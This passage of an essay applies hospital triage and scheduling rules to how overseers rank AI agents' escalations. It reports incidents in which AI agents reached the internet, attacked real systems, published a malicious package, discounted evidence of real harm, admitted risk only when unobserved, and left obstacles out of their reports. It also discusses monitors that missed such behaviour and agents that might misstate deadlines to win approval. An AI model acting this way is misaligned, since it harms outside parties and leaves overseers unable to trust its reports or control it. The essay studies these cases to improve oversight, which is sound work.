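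Saghafian and colleagues also tested separate streams for simple and complex patients, ranking patients by urgency within each. This worked better than separating patients by urgency and ranking them by complexity, but worse than a single queue in the new order, unless separation also sped up the treatment of simple patients.

Shryock (2026) reports on a 13-week field trial at Mayo Clinic Arizona that used a data-driven protocol to decide where in the department to treat each of more than 11,000 patients. The average stay fell by 11 minutes with no loss of safety and no extra staff or beds. The trial supports using triage information to direct patients, but it did not test the c/s order.

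### Two opposite uses of effort

The c/s rule ranks patients by the harm from each minute of waiting (c) divided by expected treatment time (s). Patients who need more work move back because treating them makes everyone else in the queue wait longer. The Emergency Severity Index instead moves stable patients up if they need more resources, which in scheduling terms means using resource need as evidence of a higher c.

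Both can recommend the same order. A patient who needs more work should still go first if:

c of the longer case ÷ c of the shorter case > s of the longer case ÷ s of the shorter case

Suppose the 22-year-old with possible appendicitis will take 25 minutes of a doctor's time and the person with the lost inhaler will take 5. The 22-year-old should go first if each minute of delay is likely to do them more than five times as much harm as it would do the other person. That seems a reasonable assumption, since the other person needs a repeat prescription. The man who has been tired for three months doesn't meet the equivalent condition when compared with the woman with toothache, so the c/s rule puts her first, reversing the index's order.

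The index's resource count is too crude to serve as s, and the right measure depends on what is scarce. In Vancouver, doctors were scarce. Where treatment rooms run out first, s should be the total time a patient occupies a room, including the wait for results.

In complexity-augmented triage, greater expected effort can raise a patient's priority at one step and lower it at another. When a hospital uses the index, needing several resources can raise a patient from level 4 to level 3, and needing only one interaction with a doctor then moves that patient forward within level 3. The two steps are compatible because the nurse judges each separately. A single "effort" score could not do both, since a high value would have to move the patient up for the danger it suggests and down for the time it takes.

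## What harm, time and effort mean for an AI agent's escalation

A patient's illness carries on while the patient waits. An AI agent can sometimes stop, and this changes what urgency means for an escalation.

Suppose an agent tidying a company's database asks permission to delete 10,000 old customer records and does nothing more until someone replies. This is a blocking request. Another agent, which looks after the company's servers, reports that a disk will be full in 40 minutes and the online shop will then stop taking orders. It asks which files it may delete. This is a non-blocking request, because the danger continues while the overseer reads the message.

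### Potential harm

Potential harm, the counterpart of severity, is the damage that could follow if the agent does the wrong thing or if nobody deals with a danger it has reported. It depends on how large the damage would be, how likely it is, and how much of it someone could undo. These can be combined into a single figure:

expected harm = probability of the damage × cost of the damage after any repair

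Suppose there is a 5% chance that the company still needs the customer records. If a backup exists, a mistake might cost $400 of an engineer's time, so the expected harm is $20. Without a backup, the loss might be $200,000 and the expected harm $10,000. The agent would run the same command in both cases, and it may not be able to tell whether a backup exists.

A 5% chance of losing $200,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million both have an expected harm of $10,000. A company that could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one should treat the two requests differently, so an escalation should give the size and probability of the harm separately.

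An escalation can involve high potential harm without needing a quick answer, just as a patient with terminal cancer can be severely ill without needing immediate care. If an agent reports that it has emailed a customer list to a stranger, the damage may be serious. But if nobody can recall the message, a reply after five minutes may achieve little more than a reply after an hour.

### Time until harm

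Time until harm is how long remains before an answer can no longer prevent the damage. An overseer has to open the request earlier than that, because deciding takes time and so does carrying out the decision:

latest time to open = time until harm − minutes to decide − minutes for the decision to take effect

If a disk will be full in 40 minutes, the overseer needs 10 minutes to choose which files to delete, and the deletion takes 5 minutes, someone must open the agent's request within 25 minutes.

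The request about customer records has no such deadline, because the records are safe as long as nobody answers. While a blocking request waits, the only loss is work, because the agent is idle and so are any people or other agents who need its results. That loss can be large if fifty agents are idle at once, but only a wrong answer from the overseer can harm the records.

Time until harm therefore depends on what happens if nobody replies, which the wording of a request can obscure. If an agent announces that it will delete the records at 15:00 unless someone objects, its request is non-blocking and has a deadline of 15:00. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the shop running on incomplete data. This request is also non-blocking, because the danger continues while the agent waits.

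Sometimes the harm has already begun. Suppose a monitoring program raises an alert while an agent is emailing customers the wrong price, at ten emails a minute. The time until harm is zero, so it doesn't help rank this alert against others where harm has also begun. The overseer needs to know how fast the harm is growing, which is the harm per minute used in scheduling rules.

OpenAI had a real alert of this type on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training got online through a loophole in an environment that was supposed to be closed and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's timeline, reported in the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Yet OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the agent, as Stan's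 *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) also reports. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the system meant to shut down the training run automatically had failed.

Emergency departments usually measure waiting time up to when a doctor or nurse first sees the patient. By that measure the alert waited only three minutes, but almost all of the delay came after someone had started to deal with it. For a non-blocking escalation, waiting time should include everything up to when the danger stops.

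### Turning a non-blocking request into a blocking one

OpenAI has since described a faster way to stop its models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central system for stopping research jobs. According to *Control Room*, OpenAI's page about that system, a model's output halts within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job, and it also halts if the system breaks down.

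The stop acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into a particular program. 日本時事新聞 reports that the 35-second delay occurs because the system briefly stores the results of permission checks, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

A reliable pause lets an overseer turn a non-blocking request into a blocking one. In the email example, if the overseer took 35 seconds to pause the agent, about six more messages would go out. If the agent kept running while the overseer spent 20 minutes working out the right price, 200 would go out. Once the agent is paused, the overseer can take those 20 minutes or answer something more pressing first. Painkillers given at the triage desk work similarly.

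The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, which can come after the danger has started. In September, a reviewer who paused the job immediately on opening the alert could have been about 18 minutes behind the agent. An automatic stop removes the wait for a reviewer. Under OpenAI's current arrangements for research, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system calls security staff and stops the job. If that works, the request is already blocking the job when a person first reads it.

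Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic analysed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Once the package was public, pausing the model would not have prevented another installation. Pausing would not help with the full disk either, because customers' orders are filling it.

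The agent also needs a way to stop working on a task, because otherwise it cannot send a blocking request about that task. In another of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

### Overseer effort

Overseer effort is the number of minutes a person needs to understand an escalation and decide what to do. It includes reading the request, checking the facts and writing a reply, but not the work the agent does afterwards. It can be much shorter than the time before the agent gets an answer. If the overseer spends three minutes writing to a colleague, waits two hours for the reply and then decides in two minutes, the effort is five minutes.

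An agent can reduce this effort by doing more of the work before it asks. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an example from Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because a model's responses were stalling partway through. An AI agent took 13 minutes and 35 seconds to rule out competing explanations and write a diagnosis with a recommended next step. The engineer on call read it, made the decision and typed one sentence.

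The investigation saved the engineer work, but customers were having problems while it ran. For a blocking request, a long investigation only delays the task a little, so it usually makes sense to prepare a good brief. For a non-blocking request, the investigation uses up time that the overseer may need. An agent that has 40 minutes before a disk fills up should send a short warning at once and add the details later.

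Effort also depends on how much the overseer checks. A person might accept a well-written brief in one minute, or spend twenty confirming that the evidence supports it. The longer check is worthwhile for an irreversible deletion, but probably not for a change that takes a minute to undo. Requests with high potential harm therefore tend to need more effort, even when the question is simple.

For some escalations, it helps to estimate the time needed for the urgent decision separately from the rest. An overseer may need one minute to see that an agent should stop, which is urgent, and another forty to decide what it should do next, which can wait. The quick electrocardiogram for Canadian patients with chest pain likewise separates a short, urgent check from the longer assessment.

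Small amounts of effort add up when there are many agents. OpenAI's account of its safeguards mentions a project in which 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each agent sent one request a day and each request took two minutes to answer, answering them all would take 333 hours, or a day's work for about 42 people.

### How well agents judge harm

In all four incidents that Anthropic analysed, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access to the real internet. To judge how much harm an attack could do, Claude had to work out whether its target was real.

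In its written reasoning, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly treated its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic then showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the same tool outputs, one at a time and without the earlier context. These instances were much more likely to read the outputs as evidence of a real system. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but discounted it while pursuing the task. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning".

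The researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from particular points in the record, with stronger signs that its surroundings were real. It acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. An agent may therefore estimate harm reasonably and still carry on without waiting for an answer.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. It almost never questioned this assumption. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. A person running the test could have said in one sentence whether the company was part of the exercise, so escalating would have taken very little overseer effort, while the potential harm from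 the attack was high.

Models' answers about harm may also depend on who will read them. Under later questioning, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This is worrying for a system that relies on agents' own ratings, because someone else always reads an escalation.

The conditions were unusual because the models had instructions to attack a target and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Newer models also did better. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

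The incidents are evidence that an agent can badly misjudge harm in the middle of a task, but they do not measure how accurately agents rate harm when they stop to ask. To find out, researchers would have to collect agents' ratings of ordinary requests and compare them with independent assessments, as others have done with nurses' triage levels.

Agents can also leave out information that the overseer needs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose the agent tidying the database could not open the list of active customers and decided from the dates alone which records were old. If its request does not mention this, the overseer will underestimate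 the chance of a mistake and the amount of checking needed.

Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. It may therefore help to have agents answer a fixed set of questions in every escalation, including what they tried and could not do. Triage nurses likewise check breathing and circulation whether or not the patient mentions them.

### Estimating time and effort

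Some deadlines can be looked up, such as the hour when a security certificate expires, while others have to be forecast. A disk that has 12 gigabytes free and is filling at 0.3 gigabytes a minute will be full in 40 minutes, or in 20 if orders pick up and the rate doubles. Ordinary monitoring software can make this calculation as well as an agent can, and can repeat it every minute while the request waits.

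Harm that depends on other people's choices is harder to predict. If an agent has accidentally published a password, nobody knows whether a stranger will use it in five minutes or never. A single estimate of the time until harm would be misleading, so the cautious course is to treat the harm as immediate and change the password.

The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI did not test whether agents can forecast such deadlines. A company could test its own agents by recording each predicted deadline and checking it later. It would learn little from cases in which an overseer prevented the harm, because it couldn't see when the harm would have occurred. Successful treatment makes triage hard to evaluate for the same reason. Predictions about expiry dates and disks would be easier to check than predictions about leaked passwords.

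An agent will have trouble estimating how much effort a request requires from an overseer, because it usually cannot tell what the overseer already knows. An engineer who designed a database may need one minute for a request about it that would take a new colleague thirty. The best guide is probably how long the same team took to handle similar requests in the past, though these times can overstate the effort because an overseer may open a request and then take a break.

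Nurses in hospitals often mispredicted how many resources a patient would need, which suggests that estimates of the effort a request will take will also be rough. A team should check its estimates before ranking requests by them.

Approval rates are weaker evidence than they look. If an overseer approves 97 of 100 requests, the agent may be asking about harmless actions, or the overseer may have stopped reading. Someone would have to examine a sample of the approvals to tell the difference. Figures on what agents do can be just as easy to misread. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the Kiro agent's tool calls only read information, and that the team can put controls on the rest. At most about 31 calls in every thousand could therefore change something, but this doesn't measure how often the agent stopped to ask.

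### Why the agent should not assign its own rank

In an emergency department, the patient describes the problem and the nurse assigns the triage level. The nurse judges all patients by the same rules, can check their accounts against signs such as pulse and breathing, and gains nothing by putting a particular patient first. This guards, for example, against patients who exaggerate their pain.

An agent could also benefit from inaccurate ratings, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. If its developers rewarded it for completing tasks, training may have favoured whatever ratings bring quick approval. The table shows what can happen when an agent gets each criterion wrong.

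| Criterion | Effect of overstating it | Effect of understating it |
|---|---|---|
| Potential harm | The request moves up if harm sets the order, but the overseer checks it more carefully | The overseer may approve it with little checking, or the agent may never ask |
| Time until harm | The request moves back if deadlines set the order, and the harm may come before anyone looks | The request moves up, and the overseer feels pressure to decide quickly |
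| Overseer effort | The request moves back if short cases go first, and a busy overseer may tell the agent to decide for itself | The request moves up if short cases go first, and the overseer may approve it after a glance |

Exaggerating potential harm has a drawback for an agent that needs approval, because it attracts scrutiny as well as attention. A falsely short deadline does not have this drawback, because it moves the request forward and gives the overseer a reason not to check it. Understating the effort a request requires has the same two advantages. If many agents drift towards short deadlines, overseers can no longer use deadlines to tell which requests are more urgent.

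Giving the ranking to a separate program solves only part of the problem. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had examined in depth. Monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event would have caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the surroundings were simulated and no real harm was occurring. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in these tests, although the company already knew what it was looking for.

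People can be misled in the same way. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

Whoever assigns the rank should therefore look at the proposed action and the raw outputs before reading the agent's explanation. The fresh instances of Mythos 5, which saw the outputs without the surrounding narrative, are some evidence for this order. The explanation is still necessary, because an action that looks dangerous may have a good reason. The Canadian scale gives nurses more freedom to raise a patient's urgency than to lower it, and an assessor could adopt a similar rule. The assessor could raise the rating for potential harm on the agent's account alone, but would need independently checked evidence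 to lower it. The assessor would also need evidence before accepting a short deadline, except when acting on it causes very little disruption, as is usually true of a brief pause.

### Filters already in use

OpenAI and Anthropic already use software that judges potential harm to decide which of their agents' actions need attention. OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex to run Auto-Review, which assesses the agent's actions and sends potentially dangerous ones back to the user, according to 日本時事新聞. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which classifiers block dangerous actions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

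OpenAI's rule for research models that reach the internet is closer to a Manchester discriminator, because a single sign determines the response. The system does not have to estimate how much damage the model might do once online.

Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, using an AI agent to save time, and missed a set in which Claude had internet access. It then looked more broadly for further incidents by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2% of the total, more closely. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. In triage terms, the first search had undertriaged, and Anthropic corrected this by accepting a great deal of overtriage in the initial scan of the wider search.

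These filters decide whether an action or a record needs a closer look, but they do not decide which of forty waiting requests a person should open first. A user with one agent rarely has to make that choice, because the queue rarely holds more than one request. An overseer with many agents would receive everything the filters had stopped as a single group of risky actions, with a deletion that can wait until tomorrow next to a disk that will be full in half an hour.

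## The same escalations ranked by harm, by deadline and by effort

In this invented example, an overseer has five requests from AI agents to review. Harm is in arbitrary units, and times are in minutes from when the overseer starts.

| Request | Harm if answered late | Deadline | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment about to go out | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Suspicious use of a credential, such as a password | 60 | 10 | 10 |
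| Destructive database change, agent paused | None from waiting; 500 if it goes ahead wrongly | None | 40 |
| Scheduled public message | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Formatting question | 1 | 240 | 2 |

The overseer answers every request, one at a time and always correctly. An answer prevents the harm if it is finished by the deadline, but a late answer prevents none of it, however late it is. The database change is a blocking request, so waiting does no harm apart from leaving that agent idle, which is not counted in this example.

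### One overseer

The table shows the minute at which the overseer finishes each answer.

| Rule | Order and finishing times | Late | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harm first | Database 40, payment 60, credential 70, message 75, formatting 77 | Payment, credential, message | 180 |
| Earliest deadline first | Credential 10, message 15, payment 35, formatting 37, database 77 | Payment | 100 |
| Least effort first | Formatting 2, message 7, credential 17, payment 37, database 77 | Credential, payment | 160 |
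| Best possible | Credential 10, payment 30, message 35, formatting 37, database 77 | Message | 20 |

No order meets all three deadlines, because the payment, credential and message together need 35 minutes and are all due within 30 minutes. Missing the message would do the least harm.

Ranking by harm does worst because the 500 is the damage from a wrong answer, not a late one. The overseer spends 40 minutes on the database change, the one request that could safely wait, while three deadlines pass. If the ranking used only the harm from lateness, the database change would go last and the loss would fall to 80.

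Ranking by earliest deadline correctly puts the credential alert first, but then puts the message before the payment. The five minutes spent on the message prevent 20 units of harm but cause 100, because the payment then finishes five minutes late. Ranking by least effort starts with a formatting question that could have waited four hours. The credential alert takes ten minutes to handle and is due in ten, so handling anything else first makes it late.

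Ranking the escalations by the harm from lateness divided by effort, as in the c/s rule, happens to give the best order here. The credential scores 6 a minute, the payment 5, the message 4, the formatting question 0.5 and the database change 0.

### A timer on the database change

In a variant of this example, only the database change differs. It will run by itself at minute 60 unless the overseer has answered by then, and the harm if it runs is 500.

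| Rule | Order and finishing times | Late | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harm first | Database 40, payment 60, credential 70, message 75, formatting 77 | Payment, credential, message | 180 |
| Earliest deadline first | Credential 10, message 15, payment 35, database 75, formatting 77 | Payment, database | 600 |
| Least effort first | Formatting 2, message 7, credential 17, payment 37, database 77 | Credential, payment, database | 660 |
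| Best possible | Payment 20, database 60, formatting 62, credential 72, message 77 | Credential, message | 80 |

Ranking by harm is now the best of the three simple rules instead of the worst, although the overseer does the same things at the same times. The 500 now depends on when the answer comes, so starting with the database change makes sense.

Earliest deadline first fails because the overseer starts on the payment at minute 15, when it can no longer be finished in time, and works on it for 20 minutes. The database change had to start by minute 20, so it is late as well. Buttazzo, Spuri and Sensini (1995), in *Value vs. Deadline Scheduling in Overload Conditions*, call this the "domino effect", in which one missed deadline causes the next.

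Skipping requests whose deadlines can no longer be met keeps one missed deadline from causing others. Ranking by deadline, the overseer would skip the payment at minute 15, finish the database change at minute 55 and lose only 100. Skipping helps the other two rules much less. Least effort first would still lose 560, because the database change would finish at minute 67, and harm first would still lose 180. In practice, someone would also have to deal with the payment after it had gone out.

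A more careful method is to drop a request before it makes others miss their deadlines. Buttazzo and his co-authors simulated queues of 100 computing jobs, each with a deadline and a value. When the system rejected no jobs, earliest deadline first did best at low load, but its performance collapsed under overload, where ranking by value per minute of work did best. When the system rejected the least valuable job whose removal would let the others finish on time, earliest deadline first beat the other rules except under very heavy overload.

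In the first version of the example, this method drops the message and loses 20, the best possible result. With the timer, the payment is the only request whose removal alone lets everything else fit, so the method drops it and loses 100, although dropping both the credential alert and the message would lose only 80. *Improving rewards in overloaded real-time systems* (2018) describes the same weakness, in which a scheduler drops one valuable job when dropping several small ones would lose less value.

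A team that tried to minimize the number of late answers would make the same mistake, because dropping the payment leaves one answer late, while the best order leaves two. The Moore-Hodgson method, described in *Elements of Scheduling* (2020), finds the order with the fewest late jobs, so it would drop the payment too.

### Two overseers

Return to the first version, without the timer, and add a second overseer. Whoever is free takes the next request in the ranking.

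| Rule | First overseer | Second overseer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harm first | Database 40 | Payment 20, credential 30 (late), message 35 (late), formatting 37 | 80 |
| Earliest deadline first | Credential 10, formatting 12, database 52 | Message 5, payment 25 | 0 |
| Least effort first | Formatting 2, credential 12 (late), database 52 | Message 5, payment 25 | 60 |

There is now enough time to meet every deadline, and ranking by earliest deadline does so. Ranking by harm occupies one overseer with the database change for 40 minutes, which leaves the other with 35 minutes of work due within 30 minutes, as before. Ranking by least effort puts the two-minute formatting question first, which makes the credential alert two minutes late.

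The losses are the same with the timer, so adding a second overseer cuts the loss under earliest deadline first from 600 to zero. With two overseers, this rule can miss a deadline that another order would meet, but that does not happen here.

Ranking by deadline can suddenly become much less effective as load rises. *Myopic Policies for Non-Preemptive Scheduling of Jobs with Decaying Value* (2016) reports a simulation of patients whose benefit from treatment shrank as they waited. With up to 75 patients, earliest deadline first did only slightly worse than two rules that accounted for this benefit. With 100 or more, its results fell substantially. The paper advises against using it for patients, partly because the load at which results fall is hard to know in advance. An overseer's queue has the same problem if it is manageable on most days but overloaded on a few.

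### How one request reorders the others

If the credential alert were not in the first queue, a single overseer should answer the message before the payment. This would finish them at minutes 5 and 25 and lose nothing, while the opposite order would lose 20. With the alert in the queue, the payment should go before the message, so no fixed score for each request can produce the right order in both cases.

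In *Scheduling Impatient Jobs in a Clearing System*, Argon, Ziya and Righter (2007) modelled casualties after a disaster, some of whom die before treatment can start. They found that if the patients with the least time left are also the quickest to treat, those patients should always go first. Otherwise the best order generally depends on who else is waiting. In the example, the credential alert has the earliest deadline but takes twice as long as the message, so the condition is not met.

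Recalculating each score as time passes would solve the problem with the message and the payment, because their remaining times differ in the two queues, but it doesn't work in general. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) studied agents that share one person's attention and can also search records for the answers they need. They proved that no score based only on a task's own details and current state always picks the right question to answer first.

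The proof uses three tasks. Delaying task A does the most harm, but a search has a 75% chance of finding its answer. Delaying task B does less harm, and a search has only a 10% chance of finding its answer. Delaying task C does the least harm, but only the person can answer it. If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, because a search will probably answer A, leaving the person free for C.

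Wang and colleagues also designed a practical method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the same person. In 864 simulated queues of three or four tasks, its average result was within 0.07% of the best possible. A queue of five requests with known times doesn't need an approximation, because a computer can check all 120 possible orders.

### Danger first, then effort

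The Emergency Severity Index avoids scores by asking its questions in a fixed order. Applying it to the first queue takes some assumptions:

1. A request involves immediate danger if someone must act within ten minutes to prevent serious harm. Only the credential alert qualifies.
2. A request is high-risk if leaving it for an hour would cause at least 50 units of harm. The payment qualifies. The message falls short, and the database change does not qualify while its agent is paused.
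3. Effort ranks the remaining requests, with the largest first, as in the index.

The index's fourth question, a check of the vital signs, has no counterpart here because the example assumes that all the facts are correct.

The overseer finishes the credential alert at minute 10, the payment at 30, the database change at 70, the message at 75 and the formatting question at 77. The loss is 20, the lowest possible. Putting the smallest jobs first in the third step would also lose 20, because the message is already late by then, but the agent with the formatting question would get an answer at minute 32 instead of 77.

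This good result depends on the high-risk threshold. If 20 units of harm were enough, the message would join the payment in the high-risk group. An overseer who then took the earlier deadline first would make the payment late and lose 100 units. If the database change counted as high-risk because of its 500 units of harm and went before the payment, the loss would be 120. The index has the same weakness, because nurses often misjudge which patients are high-risk.

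The questions also don't cover whether the work will fit into the time available. With the timer, the database change becomes high-risk, and the overseer might reasonably take it after the payment because its deadline is later. It would then finish at minute 70, ten minutes too late, for a total loss of 520.

### One wrong estimate

Suppose the overseer uses the agents' estimates to find the best order for the first queue, and one estimate is wrong. The table shows the resulting loss in each case.

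| Mistake | What the overseer does | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lets the message be late | 20 |
| Message's harm is 20, but the agent reports 50 | The same | 20 |
| Message's harm is 20, but the agent reports 120 | Answers the message and payment in time, but not the credential alert | 60 |
| Payment's deadline is minute 30, but the agent reports 35 | Answers the message before the payment | 100 |
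| Database change can wait, but the agent reports a deadline of minute 40 | Starts with the database change | 180 |
| Database change will run at minute 60, but the agent reports that it has paused | Leaves the database change until last | 520 |

An error in harm matters only if it changes which request the overseer gives up. The agent could report almost three times the message's true harm without changing that choice. A five-minute error in the payment's deadline makes it appear that the overseer can handle every request on time when they can't.

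The false deadline for the database change adds 160 to the loss, because the overseer misses three real deadlines to meet it. The false report of a pause results in a loss 440 higher than that of the best possible order with the timer, so it makes sense to check that an agent has really paused before moving its request to the back.

Wang and colleagues tested how their method performs with wrong estimates of the chance that a search will succeed and of how often the person is available. With correct estimates, the method's cost averaged 0.10% above the minimum in 144 simulated queues. With wrong estimates, the average rose to at most 0.74%, but the cost in the worst single queue was 10.26% above the minimum.

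### New requests, uncertain times and hurried answers

In real queues, new requests arrive while the overseer is still working through earlier ones. Suppose a sixth request arrives at minute 12 of the first queue, when an overseer following the best order has just started on the payment. The new request needs eight minutes, is due at minute 20 and would cause 300 units of harm if answered late. Finishing the payment first would bring the total loss to 320. Switching to the new request would make the payment late but keep the total loss to 120.

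Buttazzo and colleagues cite a proof that, when a system is overloaded and future arrivals are unknown, no method can guarantee more than a quarter of the value achievable with perfect foresight. They add that the proof relies on extreme conditions, such as jobs with no time to spare, so ordinary queues should do better.

Continuing arrivals also make the overseer's overall workload important. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats escalations as a queue with random arrivals. For one overseer, its formula reduces to:

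average wait = average effort × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

The five requests take 15.4 minutes each on average. With requests like these, the average wait would be about 15 minutes if the overseer were busy half the time, 62 minutes at 80% and 139 minutes at 90%. Even the shortest of these waits is longer than the credential alert can wait. An instruction that makes agents escalate more often therefore lengthens waits unless the team adds overseers.

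The example also treats effort as certain, and its best order leaves no slack. If the credential alert takes 11 minutes instead of 10, it is late, the payment finishes at minute 31 and the message is late too. The loss jumps from 20 to 180. (An overseer who gave up on the alert at minute 10 would lose only 80, but people are not always willing to abandon a nearly finished task.)

A safer plan is to answer the message and then the payment, finishing at minutes 5 and 25, and let the credential alert be late. This loses 60 but leaves five spare minutes for the payment. For an overseer who always finishes what they start, the safer plan is better if the chance of an overrun on the alert is more than one in four:

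20 + 160 × chance of overrun > 60

The overseer in the example never makes a mistake, but a real one might save time by checking less and so risk more errors. Cutting the payment check from 20 minutes to 15 would let the overseer meet every deadline in the first queue and prevent 20 units of harm. If a wrong answer about the payment does 100 units of harm, the shorter check is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of error by less than 20 percentage points. With the timer, cutting the database check from 40 minutes to 30 would reduce the harm from 80 units to 20. A wrong approval would do 500 units of harm, so this shorter check is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of error by less than 12 percentage points.

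People appear to approve more when they have less time. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, found that patent examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them after promotions that reduced their time for each one. Overseers of AI agents may not notice a similar decline in their own scrutiny. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible error. A new display tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

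*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes sending a decision to a person only if the time available exceeds the time a competent reviewer needs. Otherwise, software should handle it within limits that people have set in advance. The credential alert fails this test because reviewing it takes ten minutes and exactly ten are available. If software suspended the credential automatically, the overseer could finish the message at minute 5 and the payment at minute 25, then investigate the credential, and lose nothing.
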